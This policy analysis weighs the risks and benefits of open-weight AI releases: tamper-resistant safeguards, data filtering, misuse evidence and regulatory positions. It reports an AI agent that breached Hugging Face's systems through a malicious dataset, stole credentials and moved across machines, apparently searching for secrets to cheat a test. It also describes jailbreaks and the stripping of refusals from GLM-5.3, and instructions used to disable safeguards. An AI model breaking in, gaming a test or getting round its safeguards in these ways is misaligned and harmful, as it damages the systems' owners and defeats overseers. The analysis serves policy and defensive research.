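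AISI has tests that could give a better measure of the lag in biology. Its trends report describes more than 280 open-ended biology questions, along with exercises in writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. AISI says it tests open models where relevant, but its published figures for the lag come from outside data on general ability. The government may therefore know more about the lag in biology than it has published.

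In OpenAI's 2025 study, a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, which gives a rough estimate of a four-month lag. This is weak evidence because it comes from one developer comparing its own models, more than a year ago, on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

A reliable estimate of the lag would be most useful in biology, because vaccines take much longer to prepare than software patches. If the lag is as short as four months, governments would have to start preparing well before any closed model reaches a dangerous level, rather than wait for a test to show that one has.

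## Can safeguards built into a model survive its release?

The added risk of an open-weight release depends heavily on whether outsiders can undo the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, only the model's own safety training still applies. If outsiders can easily remove that training, the release adds everything the unprotected model can do beyond the baseline. Otherwise, even a very capable model may add little risk.

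Most people who download a model never modify its weights, but Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to run. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of existing text models were trained specifically to disable their safeguards. A safeguard that stops 99% of attackers may therefore provide no protection if the other 1% share their work.

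Durable safeguards also don't reduce the risk from unprotected models that have already been released, so they matter most for the first open model that would otherwise reach a dangerous level of capability.

### Filtering the training data

The most promising defence is to remove hazardous documents from the training text, so that the model never learns what they contain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology, with a team from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford.

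They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on all the text. For the others, a program searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% passed without further review. The stricter version of the filter dropped the rest. The looser version also dropped them for most of the training, but in the final phase a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

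The team then asked the models about biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with knowledge useful for weapons. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that format, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning showed no noticeable decline.

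Finally, the team tampered with the models by training them further on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. After 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), the filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly weakened the safeguards the team used for comparison.

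The filter's main limit is that a model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding a second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous material, largely stopped this. But no combination of defences withstood supplied text and further training together.

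This may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point themselves. It is more convincing for experts than for novices, who may not know what to look for or how to use it. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that knows a subject will also search it better, as human experts do, but they know of no test of this in large models.

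Withstanding 10,000 training steps is also weaker protection than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues think it might cost tens of dollars. Finding good text to train on may be harder. The harmless biology documents in the experiment came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much this would slow a determined group, which would only have to do the work once.

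Filtering may also do little about skills that a model picks up later. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench still rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent", although Axios reports that the company deliberately let the model practise security tasks. Filtering the base model's training text might have made that practice less effective, but nobody has tested this. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

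### Training a model to resist tampering

Other defences act on a model that has already learned the material. "Unlearning" methods try to make it forget a subject, and tamper-resistant training aims to keep its safeguards working under further training. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that in other teams' tests, the best methods last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens.

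These figures aren't directly comparable, because one step can use many examples. O'Brien and colleagues put the outside results at dozens or hundreds of examples. By that count, the inventors' figures are at least ten times higher than the outsiders', and often much more.

The gap can arise without dishonesty, because an inventor tends to test a defence against the kinds of modification it was designed for, while an outsider can try others. The field also has no common test that covers all the main kinds of modification. Tse and colleagues cite work in which unlearning broke down after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the method had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

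The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the people who built the safeguard. The team attacked its own models, and says that such tests can only set a lower limit on what a better attacker could get out of them. But it published the models, so anyone can test them. The team also reported a failed attempt to confuse anyone who tampered with the models. Adding false information about biological threats to the training text of some models often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

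A newer approach is to train a model so that selected abilities are stored in separate parts, which the developer can leave out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

Staged release gives the developer time to find weaknesses, and defenders time to prepare, before the weights are published, which nobody can reverse. It doesn't make a safeguard last longer. A clear recent example is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested the model. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai then widened access and opened an API before it published the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by 28 August.

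Defenders got some benefit. On the day it announced the model, Z.ai launched a website disclosing that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity by its own count. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

There is much less evidence that the delay strengthened the model's safeguards. The model card lists results on 16 tests of ability but none on safeguards, and it doesn't report the partners' findings. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Kumari reports that they could also weaken the refusals in the weights while the model kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Claude probably benefited from filters that no open-weight model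 can keep. But safeguards that are this easy to bypass offer little protection after release, regardless of what was done beforehand.

A longer delay might have achieved more, but the GLM-5.3 case isn't enough to tell how much more. Z.ai and its partners could publish how many of the flaws they reported had fixes by the day the weights came out. Evaluators could also have tested the safeguards with the same methods at the start and end of the two weeks to see whether the work in between made any difference.

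### Why the results on filtering conflict

Unlike the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, OpenAI's filter was ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that much depends on how a developer filters the data, which model cards rarely describe in enough detail to compare. Filters that cover a whole scientific field also seem to work better than filters for a narrow topic.

The two teams also studied very different models. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained those models only until the unfiltered version answered half the biology questions correctly. A larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that the filter misses, or infer missing facts from permitted ones.

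Another possible explanation is that OpenAI let gpt-oss use a web browser in its worst-case biology tests. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous text they were given, so both results could be right. OpenAI's filter may have kept some knowledge out of the model, and the browser may have supplied it.

Results also vary with what a developer tries to remove. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge.

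Funders could settle much of the gpt-oss disagreement with one experiment, which would apply the same filter at several model sizes. O'Brien and colleagues themselves call for work on how filtering behaves as models grow. A team would train pairs of models at, say, 7, 30 and 120 billion parameters. Within each pair, one model would see all the text and the other would see the filtered version. An independent team would then tamper with the filtered models and calculate how much of the missing knowledge came back:

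share recovered = (Fₜ − F₀) / (U − F₀)

F₀ is the filtered model's test score before tampering, Fₜ is its score after t steps of tampering, and U is the unfiltered model's score. If the scores were 30%, 35% and 50%, tampering would have closed a quarter of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

If the share stayed low at every size, OpenAI's disappointing result would probably come from its specific filter. If the share rose with size, the finding from small models would be a poor guide to frontier models. The independent team should run every test with and without web access, because a filter that fails only with web access still protects information people can't find online. It should also choose its own tampering methods, since inventors' tests of their own safeguards have so often been too easy to pass.

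### Research questions for a public funder

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems, which fit into five questions that a funder could commission research on. They don't estimate how much computing power each problem needs, so the last column is a rough judgement based on their descriptions.

| Research question | Open problems it covers | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can filtering keep dangerous abilities out of large models? | Which harms it works for; how to extend it to more languages, media and model sizes; when abilities emerge from harmless text | Frontier-scale for a final answer |
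| Can later training make safeguards last? | Better unlearning; replacing hazardous knowledge with false beliefs; stopping models from using hazardous text they are given | Moderate, with checks on large models |
| How should testers measure tamper resistance? | Shared benchmarks; which modifications represent the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models | Large in total, but frontier-scale only for the biggest models |
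| Can developers share a model without handing over all of it? | Protecting the withheld part from theft; making split models cheaper to run; locking a model to certain hardware or encrypting it | Mostly small |
| Where did a model come from, and how did its developer train it? | Watermarks that survive modification; tracing a model's family tree; proving how a developer trained it | Small for most of the work |

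The first question is the most expensive to study because researchers can't filter the training data of an existing model and have to train new ones. The answer matters most for models of a size that few public bodies can afford to train. Researchers can mostly use published models to study the second and third questions, but repeatedly modifying a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, would still take far more hardware than most universities have.

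It would make sense to start with the third question, especially finding out which tampering tests are redundant. Every other study of safeguards would then cost less, and funders could compare the results. Parts of the last two questions can probably wait, since Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks, encryption and proofs of training to help safety only in niche cases. Current encryption methods of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger.

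## What harms and benefits can be observed after release?

Nobody holds the usage records of a downloaded model, which is why Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, call complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible." Researchers instead rely on traces that people leave in public, and each kind of trace misses some users.

### Traces that stand in for usage records

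Download counts are the most common substitute. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's complete logs from June 2020 to August 2025, presumably because four of its nine authors work there. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, but automated software still distorted the totals. For instance, one popular program for running models fetches a small, outdated model whenever its developers test their code. The researchers therefore preferred to count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This removes much of the automated traffic, but it also excludes people who still rely on a two-year-old model, and continued access to older models is one of the benefits of open weights.

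They also had to decide who gets credit when someone adapts a model. In the year to August 2025, a community that mostly repackages other developers' work to run on ordinary computers had 16.4% of downloads of new models, the largest share of any account. DeepSeek came next with 9.6%. Lambert and Brand exclude such repackaged copies when they count a model's descendants. This makes sense for measuring developers' influence, but it leaves out the copies that private users are most likely to run.

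Download counts also don't measure use, because one copy on a cloud company's servers may serve a million people while another is never opened. According to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), a study of Hugging Face, a model can attract many downloads without appearing in public applications.

Researchers can also trace which models descend from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models and drew family trees, including one that links an IBM model to 146 derivatives. These trees show which models developers built but not how people used them. They also depend heavily on a label naming the parent model, which developers can leave blank if they want to hide a model's origin. A developer can put an identifying mark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary modifications such as compression and further training can make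 current marks undetectable. UK AISI compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though people can evade it with some effort.

Another method is to scan the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with the scanning firm Censys to look for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open models at home or at work. Over 293 days they found 175,108 machines in 130 countries, at least 201 of which were using standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed both harmful and beneficial uses on machines where that setting was unchanged.

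Incident databases collect reports of harm, but they repeat their sources' errors and sometimes add new ones. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) claims that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models for scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. SentinelLABS made a much weaker claim about the same research, in which its researchers documented exposed machines and described what criminals could do with them. A count of database entries would therefore include possible crimes as if they had occurred.

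Surveys can reach people who run models in private. Nagle and Yue cite one survey-based estimate that chatbots such as ChatGPT are worth $97 billion to consumers beyond what they pay. A similar survey about open models would be harder, because people often don't know which model an app uses. Surveys would also be a poor way to measure criminal use, because few criminals would answer truthfully.

### Image models and sexual abuse

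The best-documented harm from open models is the production of sexual images without consent, including images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine such material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the IWF assessed 6,310 still images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

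Investigators have good reasons to connect much of this to open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 customised models on a single dark web forum, some of them trained on images of known victims. People can share these small files privately and use them offline. They can also remove the data that would identify the software, so analysts often can't tell which model made an image.

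Deepfakes harm adults as well as children. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models on two large model-sharing sites for making fake images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the models, and the victims ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. These counts are more informative than ordinary download figures because a model built to imitate one person has few other uses. Many listings indicated a sexual purpose, but nobody knows how many images people made.

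The size of the increase depends on the measure. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) says that reports to the IWF containing such material rose from 193 to 491. In the same year, the number of videos rose more than 260-fold, from 13 to 3,443. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, but the rise in videos is probably too large for extra searching to explain. The IWF notes that open-source video models became far more widely available that year, but closed video generators were also spreading, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the open models contributed.

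Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image models added considerable risk of this kind, and the later figures are consistent with that judgement. But many of the models involved run on a home computer and are far from the frontier. These cases are strong evidence that a release can do lasting damage, but we can infer little from them about the effects of a company publishing a language model with trillions of parameters.

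### Crime with language models

For language models, the public record seems to show the opposite. In September 2026, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, concluded in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed-weight models. It cites a Google report on criminals preparing to exploit a software flaw with an attack probably developed with AI, an Anthropic analysis of malware and stolen credentials, and OpenAI's account of a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT.

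All three examples come from companies that run closed models and employ people to look for abuse. CBS News makes the same point about a recent case in which Anthropic found that someone had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could see the accounts, so it could ban and report them, but no developer can do this with downloaded copies.

A short calculation illustrates how far this could distort the record. Let c be the true share of AI-assisted crimes that use closed models, and let d₁ and d₂ be the chances that a crime becomes documented as AI-assisted if it used a closed or an open model. The share of documented cases that involve closed models is then:

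documented share = c × d₁ / [c × d₁ + (1 − c) × d₂]

Suppose criminals use open and closed models equally often, and investigators document 10% of the cases involving closed models but only 1% of those involving open models. Closed models would then account for 91% of documented cases. Even if criminals used closed models in only a fifth of cases, the figure would be 71%. These detection rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a difference in detection could explain RUSI's finding even if criminals don't prefer closed models.

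The finding could still reflect actual use, because closed chatbots are easy to reach, need no special hardware and have usually been more capable. Some cases are also reported by people other than the model's developer. For example, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes outside security researchers' account of a low-skilled hacker whose attacks relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Its author thinks the same hacker could now manage with Qwen 3.6, a model small enough to run locally, but this is an informed guess rather than an observed case.

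Criminals have probably used closed language models heavily so far, but the available evidence can't show that they use open ones less. Police could test this by taking a random sample of fraud and hacking cases in which they seized a suspect's devices and recording every AI tool they found. Downloaded models leave files on a computer and chatbot accounts leave a browsing history, so the results would depend much less on whether a developer was monitoring use.

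There is more evidence on the supply of models without safeguards. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 such models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used these models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

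These are counts of software, not of victims. The applications had about 11,600 "stars" in total, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or roughly seven each, so most probably have few users. The most common models had between three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. 10a Labs also found that the supply of models was not limiting the growth of applications. Automation in late 2025 raised the number of new uncensored models from about 89 to 338 a month, but the growth in applications had sped up months earlier, when a popular program made existing models easier to install.

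### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to work out what happened.

Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. CBS News identifies Claude Opus and Fable as two of these models. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The attacker's data, including stolen credentials, never left the company.

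This is probably the clearest published example of an open-weight frontier model helping a defender. It is unusually clear what would have happened without the model, because the company tried closed services and they failed. But the evidence is one company's account, and Hugging Face depends on people sharing open models and has more hardware and expertise than most hacking victims. Part of the benefit also came from the closed services rejecting the company's requests. If their providers gave verified defenders a version that accepted such requests, GLM-5.2's only remaining advantage would be keeping the data in-house. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

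The investigation also shows why crime records are unreliable. After reconstructing the whole attack, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had carried it out, or whether that model was open or closed. OpenAI identified the models as its own after its security team noticed unusual activity. It said they had been looking for secret information that would help them cheat on a test, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main one as an unreleased internal prototype. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the activity and come forward.

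Test results suggest that other defenders could benefit too. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a benchmark of cyber threat intelligence work, and open models came first at both message limits. GLM-5.3-flash led at the longer limit for $2, and Kimi K3 led at the shorter one for $27. The margins were too small to separate the leaders, so the researchers consider them tied for first. A defender could therefore choose an open model for this work without measurable loss of quality.

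*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) explains that a defender who switches to open weights stops paying for a service and starts paying for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. A model that is cheap to run can cost more overall if it raises many false alarms, because people have to investigate them.

### Savings and competition

Nagle and Yue have made the most detailed estimate of what users could save by switching to open models. They used 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which companies send requests to many models. Closed models handled 80% of the traffic on average, although they cost about six times as much as open models and scored only about 10% higher on tests. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers who paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one scored better could have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025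 by switching. Their preferred estimate for the whole market is $24.8 billion a year, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, which they reached by scaling up the OpenRouter figures.

People often cite that figure as the value of open models. MIT Sloan, where Nagle works, summarises it as about $25 billion in annual savings from the best reallocation of demand. Customers could have made these savings but did not. Nagle and Yue put the savings customers did make at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, by calculating what existing users of open models would pay if they had to switch to closed ones.

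Both estimates rest on limited data. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and the study leaves out chatbot subscriptions, models that customers have adapted and anything people run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter and decided that its data favoured models not available elsewhere. Test scores also don't measure everything customers value, such as reliability or a contract with a company they can sue, so some of the "unrealised" savings may be what customers pay for things that open models don't provide. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, although the authors report both the smaller and larger figures and acknowledge these limits.

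Use of open models has risen sharply since then. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the four leading US developers' closed models fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold because total traffic grew more than a hundredfold. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved everything from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

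The savings vary greatly between releases. DeepSeek R1 cost about 1/27 as much per word as OpenAI's comparable o1-preview. Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 worked at about half the speed. Taboga also stresses that releasing weights is different from running a service. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computers to meet demand.

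Share prices give some indication of which companies investors expected to lose from the competition. Nvidia's shares fell 17% after DeepSeek R1, apparently because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3's announcement, the largest falls were at other Chinese AI companies, with Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, down 35%. Taboga does not treat these falls as effects of the releases, since the period around the Kimi K3 announcement also included company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot had also not yet published Kimi K3's weights, so we can't use the share prices to separate the effect of openness from that of a strong new competitor.

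### Research, privacy and languages

Researchers have done a good job of documenting the use of open weights in science, but not the value of the results. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Paper counts don't show how much of the work would have happened anyway on smaller models, or whether it made any system safer. A better measure would be how many of the safety methods developers now use began as outside research on open weights.

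Researchers also need a model's training data to study how training shaped it, and developers are publishing less of that data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

The evidence on privacy consists mostly of examples such as Hugging Face's. Data kept on one's own machine can still leak. Almost half of the machines in the SentinelLABS scan advertised that their models could run code or use other software, and a stranger could potentially trick such a model into handing over private files. A fair study of privacy would have to subtract these leaks from those that open models prevent.

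Even fewer measurements exist for smaller languages. Longpre and colleagues recorded which languages their 2,875 most important models supported, but this doesn't show whether speakers of Welsh or Wolof use the models, or get better answers from them than from a closed chatbot.

The OECD warned that many benefits of open weights depend on computing power, data and skilled people. The table shows how that warning applies to each of the benefits above.

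| Benefit | Best evidence so far | Needed besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper AI services | $350 million to $1.23 billion a year (Nagle and Yue) | A company with enough chips to host the model |
| Defence against hacking | One investigation that took hours instead of days (Hugging Face) | Hardware and security staff |
| Study of a model's internal workings | Counts of papers | Computing power, which grows with the model |
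| Study of how training shaped a model | Little, and data disclosure is falling | Training data, code and often a great deal of computing power |
| Privacy | Individual examples | Hardware and a secure set-up |
| Better service in smaller languages | Lists of supported languages | Text in the language and computing power for further training |

### A study design that could catch both sides

Researchers could learn much more by comparing how two similar areas change after a major release, one that the release should affect and one that it should not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The IWF's figures almost make this comparison possible, because open video models spread in 2025, while open image models had been available for years. If the IWF's analysts had simply searched harder in 2025, they should have found more videos and more still images. A much larger rise in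 videos than in still images would suggest that the new video tools were responsible, though not the open ones in particular.

Researchers could study the effects of releasing GLM-5.3, whose main advance was in hacking, by comparing break-ins that exploit software flaws with break-ins that use stolen passwords. The release should mainly affect the first kind, while general trends, such as the number of criminals or companies' willingness to report attacks, would affect both. The figures below are invented.

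| Break-ins per month | Year before release | Year after release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through software flaws | 400 | 520 | +120 |
| Through stolen passwords | 500 | 560 | +60 |

If A is the affected area and B is the comparison, the estimated effect is:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀) = 120 − 60 = 60 more break-ins a month

This number would combine the effects of attackers who use the model to break in and defenders who use it to find and fix flaws first. A negative result would mean that defenders had gained more. To separate the two effects, researchers could also record how quickly programmers fix reported flaws. They could similarly compare what customers pay for work the new model does well with what they pay for work it can't do, such as making video.

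Such a study needs a lot of data. Even if the counts varied only by chance, comparing one month before with one month after would give a margin of error of about 87 break-ins, too wide to detect an effect of 60. Using a full year on each side would reduce the margin to about 25, but several newer models could appear in that time, and their effects would mix with those of GLM-5.3. Researchers can address this by repeating the comparison over many releases and checking whether larger jumps in ability are followed by larger effects.

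Other events also happened close to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Selected defenders already had Mythos Preview, and Z.ai opened an API for GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Researchers could therefore estimate the effect of GLM-5.3's arrival more easily than the effect of its openness. Comparing it with a similar model that remained available only through an API would help isolate the effect of openness.

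The comparison area can also bias the estimate. If criminals stopped stealing passwords because software flaws had become easier to exploit, password break-ins would fall and the estimate would be too high. Researchers should check that the two kinds of break-in rose and fell together in the years before the release. They should also choose their measures in advance, because a company that changed how it records attacks partway through would distort the comparison. Rare disasters would not appear in monthly counts, so laboratory tests would still be the main evidence about them.

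## Would better evidence change any decision?

Research can change a release decision only if some possible finding would lead the people making it to choose differently. Few people in the dispute say what finding would change their minds, but their published positions show what they would do without more evidence and who they think should have to produce it.

### The main positions

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, is the best-known case for letting developers publish weights by default. It was a response to the arrival of Kimi K3, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The first signatories were Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and 21 others. A later version adds OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and the letter now has more than 230 signatories, according to dri.es' *Responsibility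 follows control*.

Nvidia and the other signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but still oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". It is unclear whether a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm in this sense. If it can, a trial showing large uplift could justify stopping a release. If only harm to actual victims counts, the evidence will always come after the weights are public.

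AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) is more explicit. It argues that regulators should permit powerful open models unless one poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply, and that the evidence for such a risk should meet a minimum level of confidence. In August 2025, the article judged that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is much harder to maintain for hacking now, so by its own standard its position should already have shifted somewhat. The article also supports public funding for better evaluation methods and would accept, if necessary, a requirement for outside testing before release.

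The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the greater risk is that government restrictions would harm innovation and liberty. Evidence about misuse would probably change this view less, because much of its objection is to government choosing between kinds of AI at all.

Dario Amodei prefers controls that depend on what a model can do. In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated banning open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Whether open models pose more risk, he wrote, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". But he did not say which test results should stop a release, so a government adopting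 his proposal would still have to choose a threshold.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Brussels think tank CFG propose tiers of access. Developers would need credible evidence that a model's risks can be managed before releasing it openly. Riskier models could be limited to vetted researchers, as some medical databases are, or kept in a "sandbox", where researchers can work with a model without holding its weights. Some models might never qualify for open release. Better ways to trace copies or make safeguards last would make this position more favourable to open release.

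The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

### Facts, values and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are about facts. The letter's signatories think broad access helps defenders, while Amodei expects attackers to have a strong advantage in biology, where preparing a defence takes years even in the best case. Both could be right about different fields, so research would have to study each field separately to settle much of the disagreement.

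Other disagreements are about values. The AI Frontiers essay warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents essential tools from a handful of firms, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that concentrated power could let those firms shape regulation in their favour. According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of trying to do this. Economists can measure prices and market shares, but their findings cannot settle how much extra fraud a government should accept to avoid depending on a few firms.

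When evidence is limited, the release decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. An untested model can be released under the AI Frontiers standard but not under CFG's. Two officials using different standards could agree on every known fact about a model and still reach opposite decisions. Research would help both by reducing the number of cases they must decide by default.

There is already more agreement about testing models than about what to do with the results. The AI Frontiers author, Amodei, CFG and the Manhattan Institute would all accept outside or mandatory tests before at least some releases, and the July letter calls for investment in evaluation frameworks.

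### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision's outcome, on average. In the purely illustrative example below, a government can allow or restrict the release of a model, and it thinks there is a 15% chance that the added risk is high. The units are arbitrary and combine all the good and harm a release does.

| Choice | Added risk is low (85%) | Added risk is high (15%) | Average |
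|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the release | +10 | −40 | 2.5 |
| Restrict the release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the risk, then choose | +10 | 0 | 8.5 |

Without more information, the government should allow the release, because the expected value is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, compared with 0 for restricting it. If the government could learn the true risk first, it would allow the release in the low-risk case and restrict it in the high-risk case, for an expected value of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 8.5 − 2.5 = 6, which equals the expected loss it avoids (0.15 × 40).

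The best choice changes when the chance of high risk passes a threshold:

p* = B / (B + H) = 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

B is the benefit of a low-risk release and H is the net harm of a high-risk one. Information is worth the most, 8 units, when the government's estimate is 20%. At 1% it is worth only 0.4 units, because the answer would rarely change the decision.

Real tests make mistakes, so the next table shows what the government would gain from an imperfect test if it restricted every model the test flagged.

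| High-risk models the test catches | Low-risk models it wrongly flags | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 80% | 10% | 3.95 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.1 |

A poor test is therefore almost worthless for this decision, even if it tells researchers something new.

The payoffs also depend on values. Suppose a more cautious official puts the harm at −1,000 instead of −40. The threshold falls to about 1%, so this official restricts the release by default. Perfect information is worth more to this official, 8.5 units, because it would allow the release of models that are safe. But the test that catches 80% of high-risk models is worth nothing, since a model that passes still has a 3.8% chance of being high-risk, which is above the threshold. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch about 95% of high-risk models to change the decision.

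Someone who values openness for its own sake at more than 40 units would allow the release even if they were certain the risk was high. Research on risk could not change their decision, but research on whether open release disperses power might.

### If other countries publish anyway

Many opponents of restriction argue that it achieves little because foreign developers will publish similar models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the US government restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, but Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the restriction, and the model was weaker than Fable 5. The case is good evidence that foreign developers keep releasing models despite a restriction, but not that their models fully replace the restricted ones.

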